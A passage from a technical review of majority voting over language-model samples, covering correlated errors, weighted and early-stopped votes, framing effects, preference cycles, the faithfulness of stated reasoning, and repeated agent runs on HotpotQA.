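The study doesn't establish why errors coincide more. Longer reasoning may catch arithmetic slips, which lead to many different wrong answers, but not misreadings of the problem, which lead to the same wrong answer each time.

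This effect makes errors harder to outvote, so on its own it should make voting less useful. But the distribution of errors matters little when most samples are right, because the right answer wins anyway. In every comparison, reasoning reduced the share of problems where the distribution does matter, on average from 36.9% to 13.6%.

On MATH-500, voting removed about the same share of errors with and without reasoning. A vote over eight samples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning and from 84.4% to 89.4% without it. The gain was three times as large without reasoning, but the model also had three times as many errors to correct, so voting removed 31% of the errors with reasoning and 32% without it. Across all eight models, voting removed an average of 25% of errors for both the reasoning models and the others. On the other four benchmarks combined, however, it removed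 16% of the reasoning models' errors and only 9% of the others'.

Althoubi also looked at problems in the danger zone that had at least one right sample. The vote found the right answer on 9.8% of them for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. More concentrated errors could explain the reasoning models' lower rate, but the difference could also be due to chance.

On MATH-500, one Qwen3-8B sample with written reasoning was right more often than a vote over eight samples without it, and it used fewer tokens (about 5,300 compared with 9,600).

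### Giving some votes more weight

If a wrong answer has the most votes, a method that counts better samples more heavily might still choose the right one. A weighted vote gives each sample a weight $w_i$ and returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

In the example where 40% of samples are right and 50% share one wrong answer, the right answer wins a weighted vote if its samples have, on average, more than 1.25 times the weight of the samples that share the wrong answer.

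In the original study, Wang and colleagues weighted each sample's vote by the probability that PaLM had assigned to the sample's text, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. PaLM had assigned similar probabilities to all of its samples, so the weights barely differed.

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a more local measure of confidence, which they averaged over part of the reasoning, such as its last 2,048 tokens. Confidence at each token is the negative of the average log probability of the model's most probable candidates. It is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very small probabilities, whose logarithms are large and negative. With two candidates, confidence is about 2.3 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and about 0.7 if both are 0.5.

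They used the scores both to weight votes and to discard samples before voting. The table gives some of their results with 512 samples per problem. For the fourth column, they weighted each vote by the sample's average confidence over the whole text. For the last column, they kept only the 10% of samples with the most confident endings and weighted those. HMMT is a mathematics contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

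| Model and contest (2025) | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Most confident 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting alone barely changed accuracy. Discarding samples sometimes raised it a great deal, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on HMMT by 4 points, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the model's confidence in some wrong answers. Their best-known result is 99.9% on AIME, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote. The contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem.

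Althoubi tested weighting more broadly, using each of six signals from the models' own outputs as a weight, including token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words. A seventh method combined all six. After correction for the number of tests, no method significantly beat a plain vote in any of the 280 comparisons across eight models and five benchmarks. Without the correction, only five comparisons passed the 5% significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

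The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so a slight benefit is possible, but the average improvement on MATH-500 was only 0.15 points. The two studies agree about weighting, but Althoubi used eight samples per problem and didn't test discarding any, so filtering a large set of samples might still help.

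Bahuguna's data suggest why confidence in the final answer is a poor weight for votes. Even when a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the majority on its question, the option letter the model wrote was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next most probable letter. On a given question, confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

In the notation introduced earlier, $p(a \mid x, c)$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so almost all the variation between samples comes from $p(c \mid x)$, the choice of reasoning. This is expected if the reasoning states its conclusion just before the model writes the letter.

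A useful weight might therefore have to come from the reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after 75% of its tokens and had the model generate the ending again, much as in the resampling tests. An answer gets full weight if it appears in both endings and less if it appears in only one. With gpt-oss-120b on a set of difficult science problems, right answers reappeared 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%.

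Suppose a problem has only two possible answers and 40 of 100 samples are right. At those rates, about 26 of the right samples repeat their answer, compared with about 13 of the wrong ones. The remaining samples each support both answers equally, so the right answer wins with a minority of the original votes. If $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear, the right answer wins in the long run when its probability exceeds

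$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

which here is about 0.25, whereas a plain vote requires 0.5.

This example is optimistic, because the 66% and 22% are averages over many problems. A popular answer tends to reappear because it is popular, and a plain vote already takes popularity into account. If the first 75% of the text had no effect on the ending, the wrong answer in the example would reappear 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and the weighted vote would fail just as the plain one does. The method helps only to the extent that text leading to a right answer raises that answer's chance of reappearing more than text leading to a wrong answer does.

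Iwase and colleagues compared how well their signal and others separated right from wrong samples of the same problem. Theirs was best in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With Ministral 3 14B, the confidence measures from Fu and colleagues did worse than guessing on all four benchmarks, meaning that the more confident samples were more often wrong. The clearest practical benefit of the new method was that it needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which plain voting stops improving.

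### Stopping when the result is clear

Voting can also use fewer samples with little or no loss of accuracy. If the first eight samples all agree, another 40 will rarely change the result. A method called Adaptive-Consistency therefore stops sampling when the answers have converged. According to Loo, it used up to 7.9 times fewer samples while losing less than 0.1% in accuracy. Ding simulated a similar rule on stored samples and found that it needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

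Fu and colleagues also stop individual samples partway through. They first generate 16 complete samples to set a confidence threshold, then abandon any later sample whose confidence falls below it. They stop sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b used 84.7% fewer tokens with this method than with a plain vote over 512 full samples per problem, and scored 97.9% compared with 97.1%. Someone who normally votes over ten samples would save nothing, because the method starts with 16.

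These rules predict the result of the full vote, so they repeat its mistakes. Bahuguna hoped to do better by using early agreement to decide which questions needed a larger vote. The rule drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. With Qwen it used about 40 samples per question and scored 36.8%, almost the same as always voting over 64. Choosing the best sample size for each question would have scored 48.6%, although Bahuguna estimates that this figure is several points too high because the same samples were used to choose the sizes and to score them. Early agreement couldn't achieve that gain because the samples often agreed on a wrong answer.

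### When agreement is evidence

Agreement supports an answer only if right answers attract it more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If the last ratio is 1, agreement provides no information, however strong it is.

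Ding provides figures for this formula. As coursework, 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 samples in total. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time. On 77% of the questions, there was strong agreement, meaning that at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and the majority answer to those questions was right 52% of the time. These figures imply that strong agreement occurred for about 83% of right majority answers and 71% of wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.2, so it should hardly have changed anyone's confidence in GPT-4.1's answer. For GPT-4.1 mini with a chain of thought, the ratio was about 1.9, and strong agreement raised the chance of a right answer from 58% to 72%.

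The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with known versions and a fixed prompt, and again found that GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, but were no more accurate. Newer models showed a similar pattern in a small check on 48 questions. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and 36% of these majority answers were wrong. Some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would inflate these error rates.

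How well agreement predicts correctness also depends on the form of the question. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two wrong answers seldom match by chance. Althoubi's collision indices show the same contrast, with values of at most 0.26 on AIME and at least 0.61 on GPQA-Diamond.

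Multiple choice also allows lucky guesses. If a model is right with probability $a$, a random guess is right with probability $c$, and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the share of questions that it really knows is

$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Althoubi applies this formula to Gemma 3 12B, which got 38.6% of its GPQA-Diamond answers right. The formula implies that the model knew the answer 18% of the time, so about half of its right answers would be lucky guesses. No signal in the model's own output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, which limits how informative agreement between samples can be on such a test. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models often know enough to rule out some options.

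Agreement is least useful when a model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions for Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. As models improve, voting can therefore correct a smaller share of their remaining errors.

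Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. One method, semantic entropy, groups samples by meaning and treats a wide spread over the groups as a sign of error. It separated right answers from errors that varied between samples well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where guessing would give 0.5. It fails by definition on these errors, because samples that all agree have no spread to measure. More informatively, probes on the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, although they were still well above chance.

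A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because it may not make the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the original model with a probe on another model that read the same answer, which improved detection of these errors in all their tests.

Ding's results give less reason to trust agreement between models. On the 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, compared with about 5 expected from how often each model chose each letter. Tan and colleagues measured how often a second model repeats the first one's error, while Ding looked only at questions that both models had already got wrong, each with just three wrong options. On open-ended questions, a second model will often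 expose an error that the first model repeats, but when two models agree on a hard multiple-choice question, they may both have chosen the same plausible wrong option.

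## Whether voting makes judgements coherent and better explained

Many decisions given to a model, such as whether to approve a loan, can't be checked against a known correct answer. Users may still want the decisions not to depend on chance, to be consistent with each other, and to come with reasons that explain them. Voting makes decisions depend less on chance, but it doesn't reliably provide the other two.

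### What a vote removes and what it keeps

Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks option B in 40% of samples. A cue that its reasoning never mentions raises this to 60%. In a majority vote over 41 samples, the same cue raises B's chance of winning from about 10% to about 90%.

Voting makes the decisions steadier. Two votes on the same prompt match 83% of the time, compared with 52% for two single answers. Voting also makes the decisions more sensitive to the cue, as with the postcode in the loan example. The cue changes B's chance by 20 percentage points in a single sample and by about 81 points in a vote. Voting cancels out most of the random variation between samples, but not the effect of the cue, because the cue is in every prompt.

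This amplification is strongest near an even split, where a vote over 41 samples multiplies a small change about fivefold. A cue that raises B from 49% to 51% of samples raises its chance of winning from about 45% to 55%. Far from an even split, voting shrinks the change instead. If a cue raises B from 5% to 25% of samples, a single sample becomes five times as likely to give B, but B would still win fewer than one in 1,000 of the 41-sample votes.

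Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe the same division in statistical terms:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It is closer to a lack of agreement among the answers than to a lack of coherence.

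Researchers tested the effect of averaging by having OpenAI's o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and give a probability for each option. They averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 responses. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

A vote is different because it returns one option instead of an average. Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question appears in 40% of samples. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the squared error breaks down as follows.

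| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.600 |
| Average of 41 samples | 0.360 | 0.006 | 0.366 |
| Vote over 41 samples | 0.816 | 0.087 | 0.903 |

Averaging removes the variance without changing the bias, but the vote turns much of the variance into bias. If the right answer appeared in 60% of samples instead, the vote would remove most of the bias and variance, and their total would fall from 0.40 to about 0.10.

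Hägele and colleagues also found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Because these questions were also harder, they compared long and short responses to the same question. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the longer responses, although accuracy was similar. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

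The result for easy questions fits Tan and colleagues' finding that bigger models repeat a larger share of their errors every time. Hägele and colleagues found that raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error due to variance in all but one of the models they tested. Althoubi similarly found that reasoning makes errors coincide more often.

Users of the forum LessWrong have criticised the paper's broader conclusion that advanced AI will fail more through inconsistency than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experimental results also fit other conclusions. One objection in the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* is that how much of a model's error comes from variance has little to do with whether it reasons incoherently. Neither objection affects the result about averaging.

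Whether an influence counts as bias or variance depends on whether it stays the same across samples. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues gave each sample a different random set of worked examples, so the influence of any one set counted as variance, and averaging reduced it. If every sample had contained the same examples, their influence would have counted as bias. In ordinary use, every sample has the same prompt wording, so the influence of that wording counts as bias.

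### Two wordings of one choice

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, measured how much wording can affect models' choices. They gave 82 models two wordings of a dilemma in which everyone must choose A or B, 20 times each, at a temperature of 0.1. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. The first wording stresses that A is safe for the person choosing and that B could be fatal. The second stresses that everyone survives if most people choose B.

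Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% of responses to the second. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven model families.

| Family | Models | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
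| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

Voting would not fix this inconsistency. If a single model answered at the overall rates, its answers to the two wordings would differ about 67% of the time with one sample each and about 99% of the time with votes over 41 samples. Some models already answer each wording so consistently that a vote would change nothing. The three Mistral models never chose B in 60 responses to the first wording and always chose it in 60 responses to the second.

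The two wordings are not perfectly matched, since only the first says that every living human must choose, and each leaves some outcomes for the reader to infer. A change of answer could also be reasonable. If the other voters read the same text, the second wording might lead more of them to choose B, which would make B safer. The study therefore shows that the models' choice depends heavily on wording, but it does not show that they were irrational.

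The models were prompted to answer with a single letter, so many wrote no reasoning. In an exploratory comparison, models with thinking enabled chose B in 0.3% of responses under the first wording and 25.4% under the second, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% without thinking. The comparison mixes different models, so thinking may not have caused the difference. But if a single model chose B at the rates seen with thinking, voting would make its choices coherent, because A would win under both wordings.

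A user could also vary the wording between samples, just as they could shuffle the options, but the result would then depend on the mix of wordings. An equal mix of the two wordings used here would give B about 37% of the responses. A different mix could make B win, and nothing in the problem determines which mix is right.

### Steadier runs of a traffic simulation

Voting also reduced random variation, but did not remove the influence of the prompt, in a simulation of commuters by Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*. One simulated traveller stands for each of three income groups. Every day, a language model reads about that day's trips by public transport, by car, and by a combination of the two called park-and-ride. It then names the options it wants to use more often, and a fixed formula adjusts their shares. If the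 chosen options have a combined share of $s_t$ on day $t$, their new share is

$$s_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t)\,s_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1}{3+t}$$

Early choices therefore matter most. On day 0, choosing an option raises its share from 33% to 56%, while on day 29 the same choice would raise it from 33% to only 35%. An odd response in the first few days can also affect later responses, because the earlier conversation is part of the model's input.

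In the main version, Sun and Li queried the model ten times a day for each group and took a majority vote. They ran the simulation ten times with voting and compared the results with those from runs that used a single response. The table gives the typical final shares for public transport, driving and park-and-ride, in that order.

| Income group | With voting | Without voting |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 56%, about 0%, 44% | 56%, 1%, 43% |
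| Middle | 2%, 44%, 54% | 8%, 38%, 54% |
| High | about 0%, 52%, 47% | 2%, 48%, 49% |

Without voting, results varied more between runs, especially for middle- and high-income travellers, but the general pattern was the same. Poorer travellers still relied on public transport and richer ones on cars and park-and-ride. Voting used nearly ten times as many tokens.

In another test, Sun and Li kept the voting but removed details such as housing costs and car ownership from the descriptions of the travellers. The low-income group's public transport share rose from 56% to 66%, and the results varied more between runs. So the descriptions still affected the outcome despite the voting. Steadier runs also don't make the simulation more realistic, since Sun and Li did not calibrate this scenario to real commuters.

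### When majority preferences form a cycle

Choices between pairs of options provide a stricter test of coherence. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. Random variation alone can break this rule. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C but applies the ranking unreliably, picking A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. With one sample per pair, the three choices form a cycle 22% of the time, and a vote over 41 samples per pair reduces this to about 1%.

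Voting can also create cycles. Suppose instead that the model answers each question according to one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Each ranking is coherent, but two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. The model therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. The choices form a cycle a third of the time with one sample per pair, and 96% of the time with a vote over 41 samples per pair.

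Whether voting makes a model's judgements more coherent therefore depends on whether its contradictions are random deviations from a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had the models compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life. They used four versions of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

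Their test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model picks $i$ over $j$, the property requires

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12$$

A model might choose between two options by giving each a fixed score, adding independent random noise of the same kind to each score, and picking the option with the higher result. If such a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. This is because the gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring option more likely to win.

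Sampling error alone will produce some violations, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how many to expect:

1. Rank the options by their average rate of winning.
2. Fit a curve in which the chance of winning never falls as the gap in this average grows. The curve can have any other shape, so the test does not assume a particular kind of noise.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, with as many comparisons per pair as in the real data.
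4. Compare the average size of the violations in the real and simulated data.

In nearly every case, the violations were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain, even when the researchers held the prompt version and option order fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

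But not every violation produces a cycle. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 55% of the time, it violates the property, but voting over many samples would still give the coherent ranking A, B, C. Voting would produce a cycle only if the model picked A over C less than half the time. The average size of the violations therefore doesn't show how often voting would produce a cycle.

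### One ranking, several, or none

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several coherent rankings and draws one of them anew for each comparison. In their mixture model, ranking $k$ is used with probability $\pi_k$ and gives option $i$ a score $\theta_{ik}$. The chance of picking $i$ over $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

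where $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model simply tosses a coin, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and calculated an effective number from their weights. Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

The table shows this number next to the average size of the violations beyond what a single noisy ranking would produce. The violation values are medians over combinations of prompt version and order.

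| Model | Moral dilemmas: excess violation | Moral dilemmas: rankings | City populations: excess violation | City populations: rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 points | 4.89 | 1.7 points | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.6 | 3.86 | 1.7 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 | 3.0 | 3.03 |
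| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 0.02 | 1.11 |

The mixture model usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a model with one ranking did. The largest gains were on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Some of the rankings are also easy to interpret. When the researchers fitted the model to people's answers to the moral dilemmas, one ranking accounted for 59% of the comparisons and favoured children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and favoured doctors and executives.

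When a model gives several different rankings on a factual question, they are more likely to reflect confusion than a variety of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

The table also contains evidence against the proposal. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas and OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the first test rejected any single noisy ranking, but the mixture model found only one ranking. The excess violation in the OLMo case was 7.7 points. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain the violations in these two cases, and it could also contribute to the others. The highest counts are also unreliable because they are close to the limit of five, and the method became less accurate with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

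Chawla and colleagues name two other possible explanations. The model may compare different attributes in different pairs, such as age in one and profession in another, or the random noise may be correlated across options. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings, and that they have not independently confirmed that the rankings exist inside the models.

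If their proposal is right, a user could avoid cycles by asking for a complete ranking in each sample and choosing the most common one, provided that the model keeps to one ranking throughout each response. The chosen ranking would be coherent by construction, although in the Condorcet example the choice among the three rankings would be arbitrary. Voting would also hide the minority rankings that users sometimes see in single answers.

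If the proposal is wrong and the model decides each pair on different grounds, there may be no coherent ranking behind any of its answers. The fitted rankings would then only summarize its choices, and there might be no ranking in the model for a developer to strengthen. Asking for a complete ranking would still avoid cycles, but only because a ranking cannot contain them. Whether or not the proposal is right, the result of a vote over many samples on each pair depends only on the probabilities $p_{ij}$, so any cycle in those probabilities becomes a cycle in the votes.

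### A reported effect on faithfulness

Voting might also affect how well the reasoning explains the answer. Mehta (2026), a researcher at Adobe, reports large effects in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*. Mehta gave four models 100 problems from GSM8K, drew 1, 5 or 20 samples for each, and scored the samples with a version of Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test. A sample counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the vote and the share of samples that counted as faithful.

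| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithful with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that voting makes Claude "overthink", so that its reasoning becomes more faithful but less accurate. But the samples are independent, and Claude can't reconsider an answer because of other samples that it never sees. If $F_i$ is 1 when sample $i$ counts as faithful and 0 otherwise, then for any number of samples $N$

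$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\right] = \mathbb{E}[F_1]$$

Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the average but does not change the average. A rise from 0.270 to 0.891 is far too large to be chance, so something else must have changed between the two conditions.

The set of problems seems to have changed, judging by Claude's figures. Accuracy on 100 problems must be a whole percentage, so 74.3% is impossible. A rate of 0.891 is also impossible with 500 samples, since 445 would be 0.890 and 446 would be 0.892. Both figures fit a set of 35 problems, where 26 right answers make 74.3% and 156 of 175 samples make 0.891. Claude may therefore have completed only about a third of the problems in the conditions with more samples. But another of Mehta's tables has right and wrong answers for all 100 problems, so we can't tell from the published figures what happened.

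Another problem is that the scoring method counts any mismatch between the two answers as faithful, so a sample will usually look faithful if the program misreads either one. When the program finds no answer in an expected format, it takes the last number in the response, which can easily be wrong if the response was cut off at its length limit. GPT-5.2 and Claude scored only 78% with one sample, barely above the 74.4% that PaLM reached with voting in 2022, which suggests that the program misread many answers. Such errors both lower accuracy and raise the faithfulness score, which is the pattern Mehta reports for Claude.

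The smaller changes in the other models could be due to chance. With one sample for each of 100 problems, a rate near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.10, not the 0.04 that Mehta reports. The study therefore provides no good evidence that voting makes reasoning more or less faithful.

### Explaining a voted decision

Voting doesn't change any sample's reasoning, but it can change which reasoning a user sees. Suppose a cue favours option B, and 60 of 100 samples choose B. Of these, 12 mention the cue, as do 20 of the 40 samples that consider the cue and choose A. Overall, 32% of the samples mention the cue, but if the system shows the user a random sample from the majority, the chance that it mentions the cue is only 20%.

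Even a sample that perfectly explains its own answer does not explain the result of the vote. If 25 of 41 samples refuse a loan and 16 approve it, changing any one refusal to an approval still leaves a majority of 24 to 17 for refusal, so the decision does not depend on any single sample. In a vote of 21 to 20, the decision would depend on each of the 21 winning samples. When each sample has a 60% chance of choosing a given option, only about 11% of votes over 41 samples are that close.

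The winning samples may also reach the same answer for different reasons. Of the 25 refusals, ten might cite heavy debts, eight an insecure job and seven a lack of savings. Most samples would then favour refusal, but no single reason would appear in even half of the refusals. An explanation that mentioned only the debts would make the decision look better founded than it was.

A majority of samples can support a decision while a majority rejects each reason for it. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant's debts are manageable and their income is secure, and three samples assess an application. One sample judges that both conditions are met, one that only the debts are manageable, and one that only the income is secure. The vote is two to one against the loan, although two of the three samples judge the debts manageable and two judge the income secure.

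| | Debts manageable | Income secure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Sample 2 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Sample 3 | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Each sample applies the rule correctly. The majority vote is two to one to refuse the loan, but there are also two-to-one majorities that the debts are manageable and that the income is secure. Under the rule, those two findings mean approval. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when judges vote on a case. The bank could instead take a vote on each condition and then apply the rule to the results. The reasons would then support the decision, but the decision would change to approval.

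The bank could describe the vote more accurately by reporting the count and how often each reason appeared on each side. This would still omit any influence that the texts do not mention, such as the cue that raised option B from 40% to 60% of samples.

To find that influence, the bank would have to repeat the vote without the cue and compare the counts. A typical result would be 25 votes for B with the cue and 16 without it, which would be more direct evidence of the cue's influence than any of the texts. The counts are also more informative than the two winners because they show how close each vote was. But the comparison takes another 41 samples for every factor the bank wants to check. The difference could also be chance, since two votes this close to an even split would differ by at least nine about 6% of the time even if the cue had no effect.

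## Repeated runs, voting and stated reasons in agents

The bank could let the model look things up before it decides on a loan. The model would then work as an agent, repeatedly reasoning, taking an action such as a database search, and reading the result. Suppose that in one run it first checks the applicant's employment history and finds ten years in the same job. In another, it first looks up the default rate for the postcode and finds that it is high. The two runs continue from different evidence, and the reasoning in each may accurately describe what the model found without explaining why it chose that search.

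Let $h_t$ be what the model has in its prompt at step $t$: the original request plus the earlier reasoning $c$, actions $a$ and results $o$. The probability of a whole run of $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid h_t)\; p(a_t \mid h_t, c_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

A model that answers a single question samples from each of the first two factors once. The third factor describes how the outside world responds. In an agent, each draw becomes part of $h_t$ at later steps, so a chance difference in the first search can affect everything that follows.

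### Voting over runs and answering only on agreement

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* measured these differences in 8,000 runs. Four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each at temperature 0.7. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and the agent could search the titles, retrieve a paragraph or answer. The ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model.

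The table compares voting with a stricter rule, under which the system answers only if three runs agree.

| Model | One run | Vote over 3 | Vote over 10 | Accuracy when 3 agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

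Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when the runs agreed raised accuracy on the questions answered by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini, but it did not produce more right answers. GPT-5 answered 55.2% of the questions and got 88.1% of those right, or about 49 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 80 from voting. By these figures, voting would have been right on about 70% of the questions GPT-5 declined. Declining them is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, or if someone else can take over those questions.

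On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and the majority answer was wrong. Voting can't correct these errors, and the agreement rule usually doesn't filter them out. These questions account for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which is consistent with Llama's larger gain from voting. The agreement rule does better than voting because it also removes questions on which the runs vary widely, where errors are more common.

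Agreement between runs is stronger evidence of correctness for some models than for others. By the same calculation as for Ding's data, three GPT-5 runs agreed on about 61% of the questions where the vote was right and 33% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.8. For Gemini the ratio was about 1.06. Gemini's three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of all questions, but only 9% met the definition of consistently wrong, so it must often have reached the same wrong answer in different ways.

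The paper attributes the small gains from voting to early mistakes that commit the agent to a wrong path. That may be true, but the paper compares these gains with gains of 5 to 17 points for single answers, which came from much older models and up to 40 samples. Loo found almost no gain from voting on HotpotQA with a newer model, even without repeated agent runs. Recent models may repeat more of their errors across samples, whether or not they use tools.

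Agreement between runs was still a better indicator of errors than the models' stated confidence. After each run, three of the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.55, close to guessing, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for measures of agreement.

### Where runs diverge

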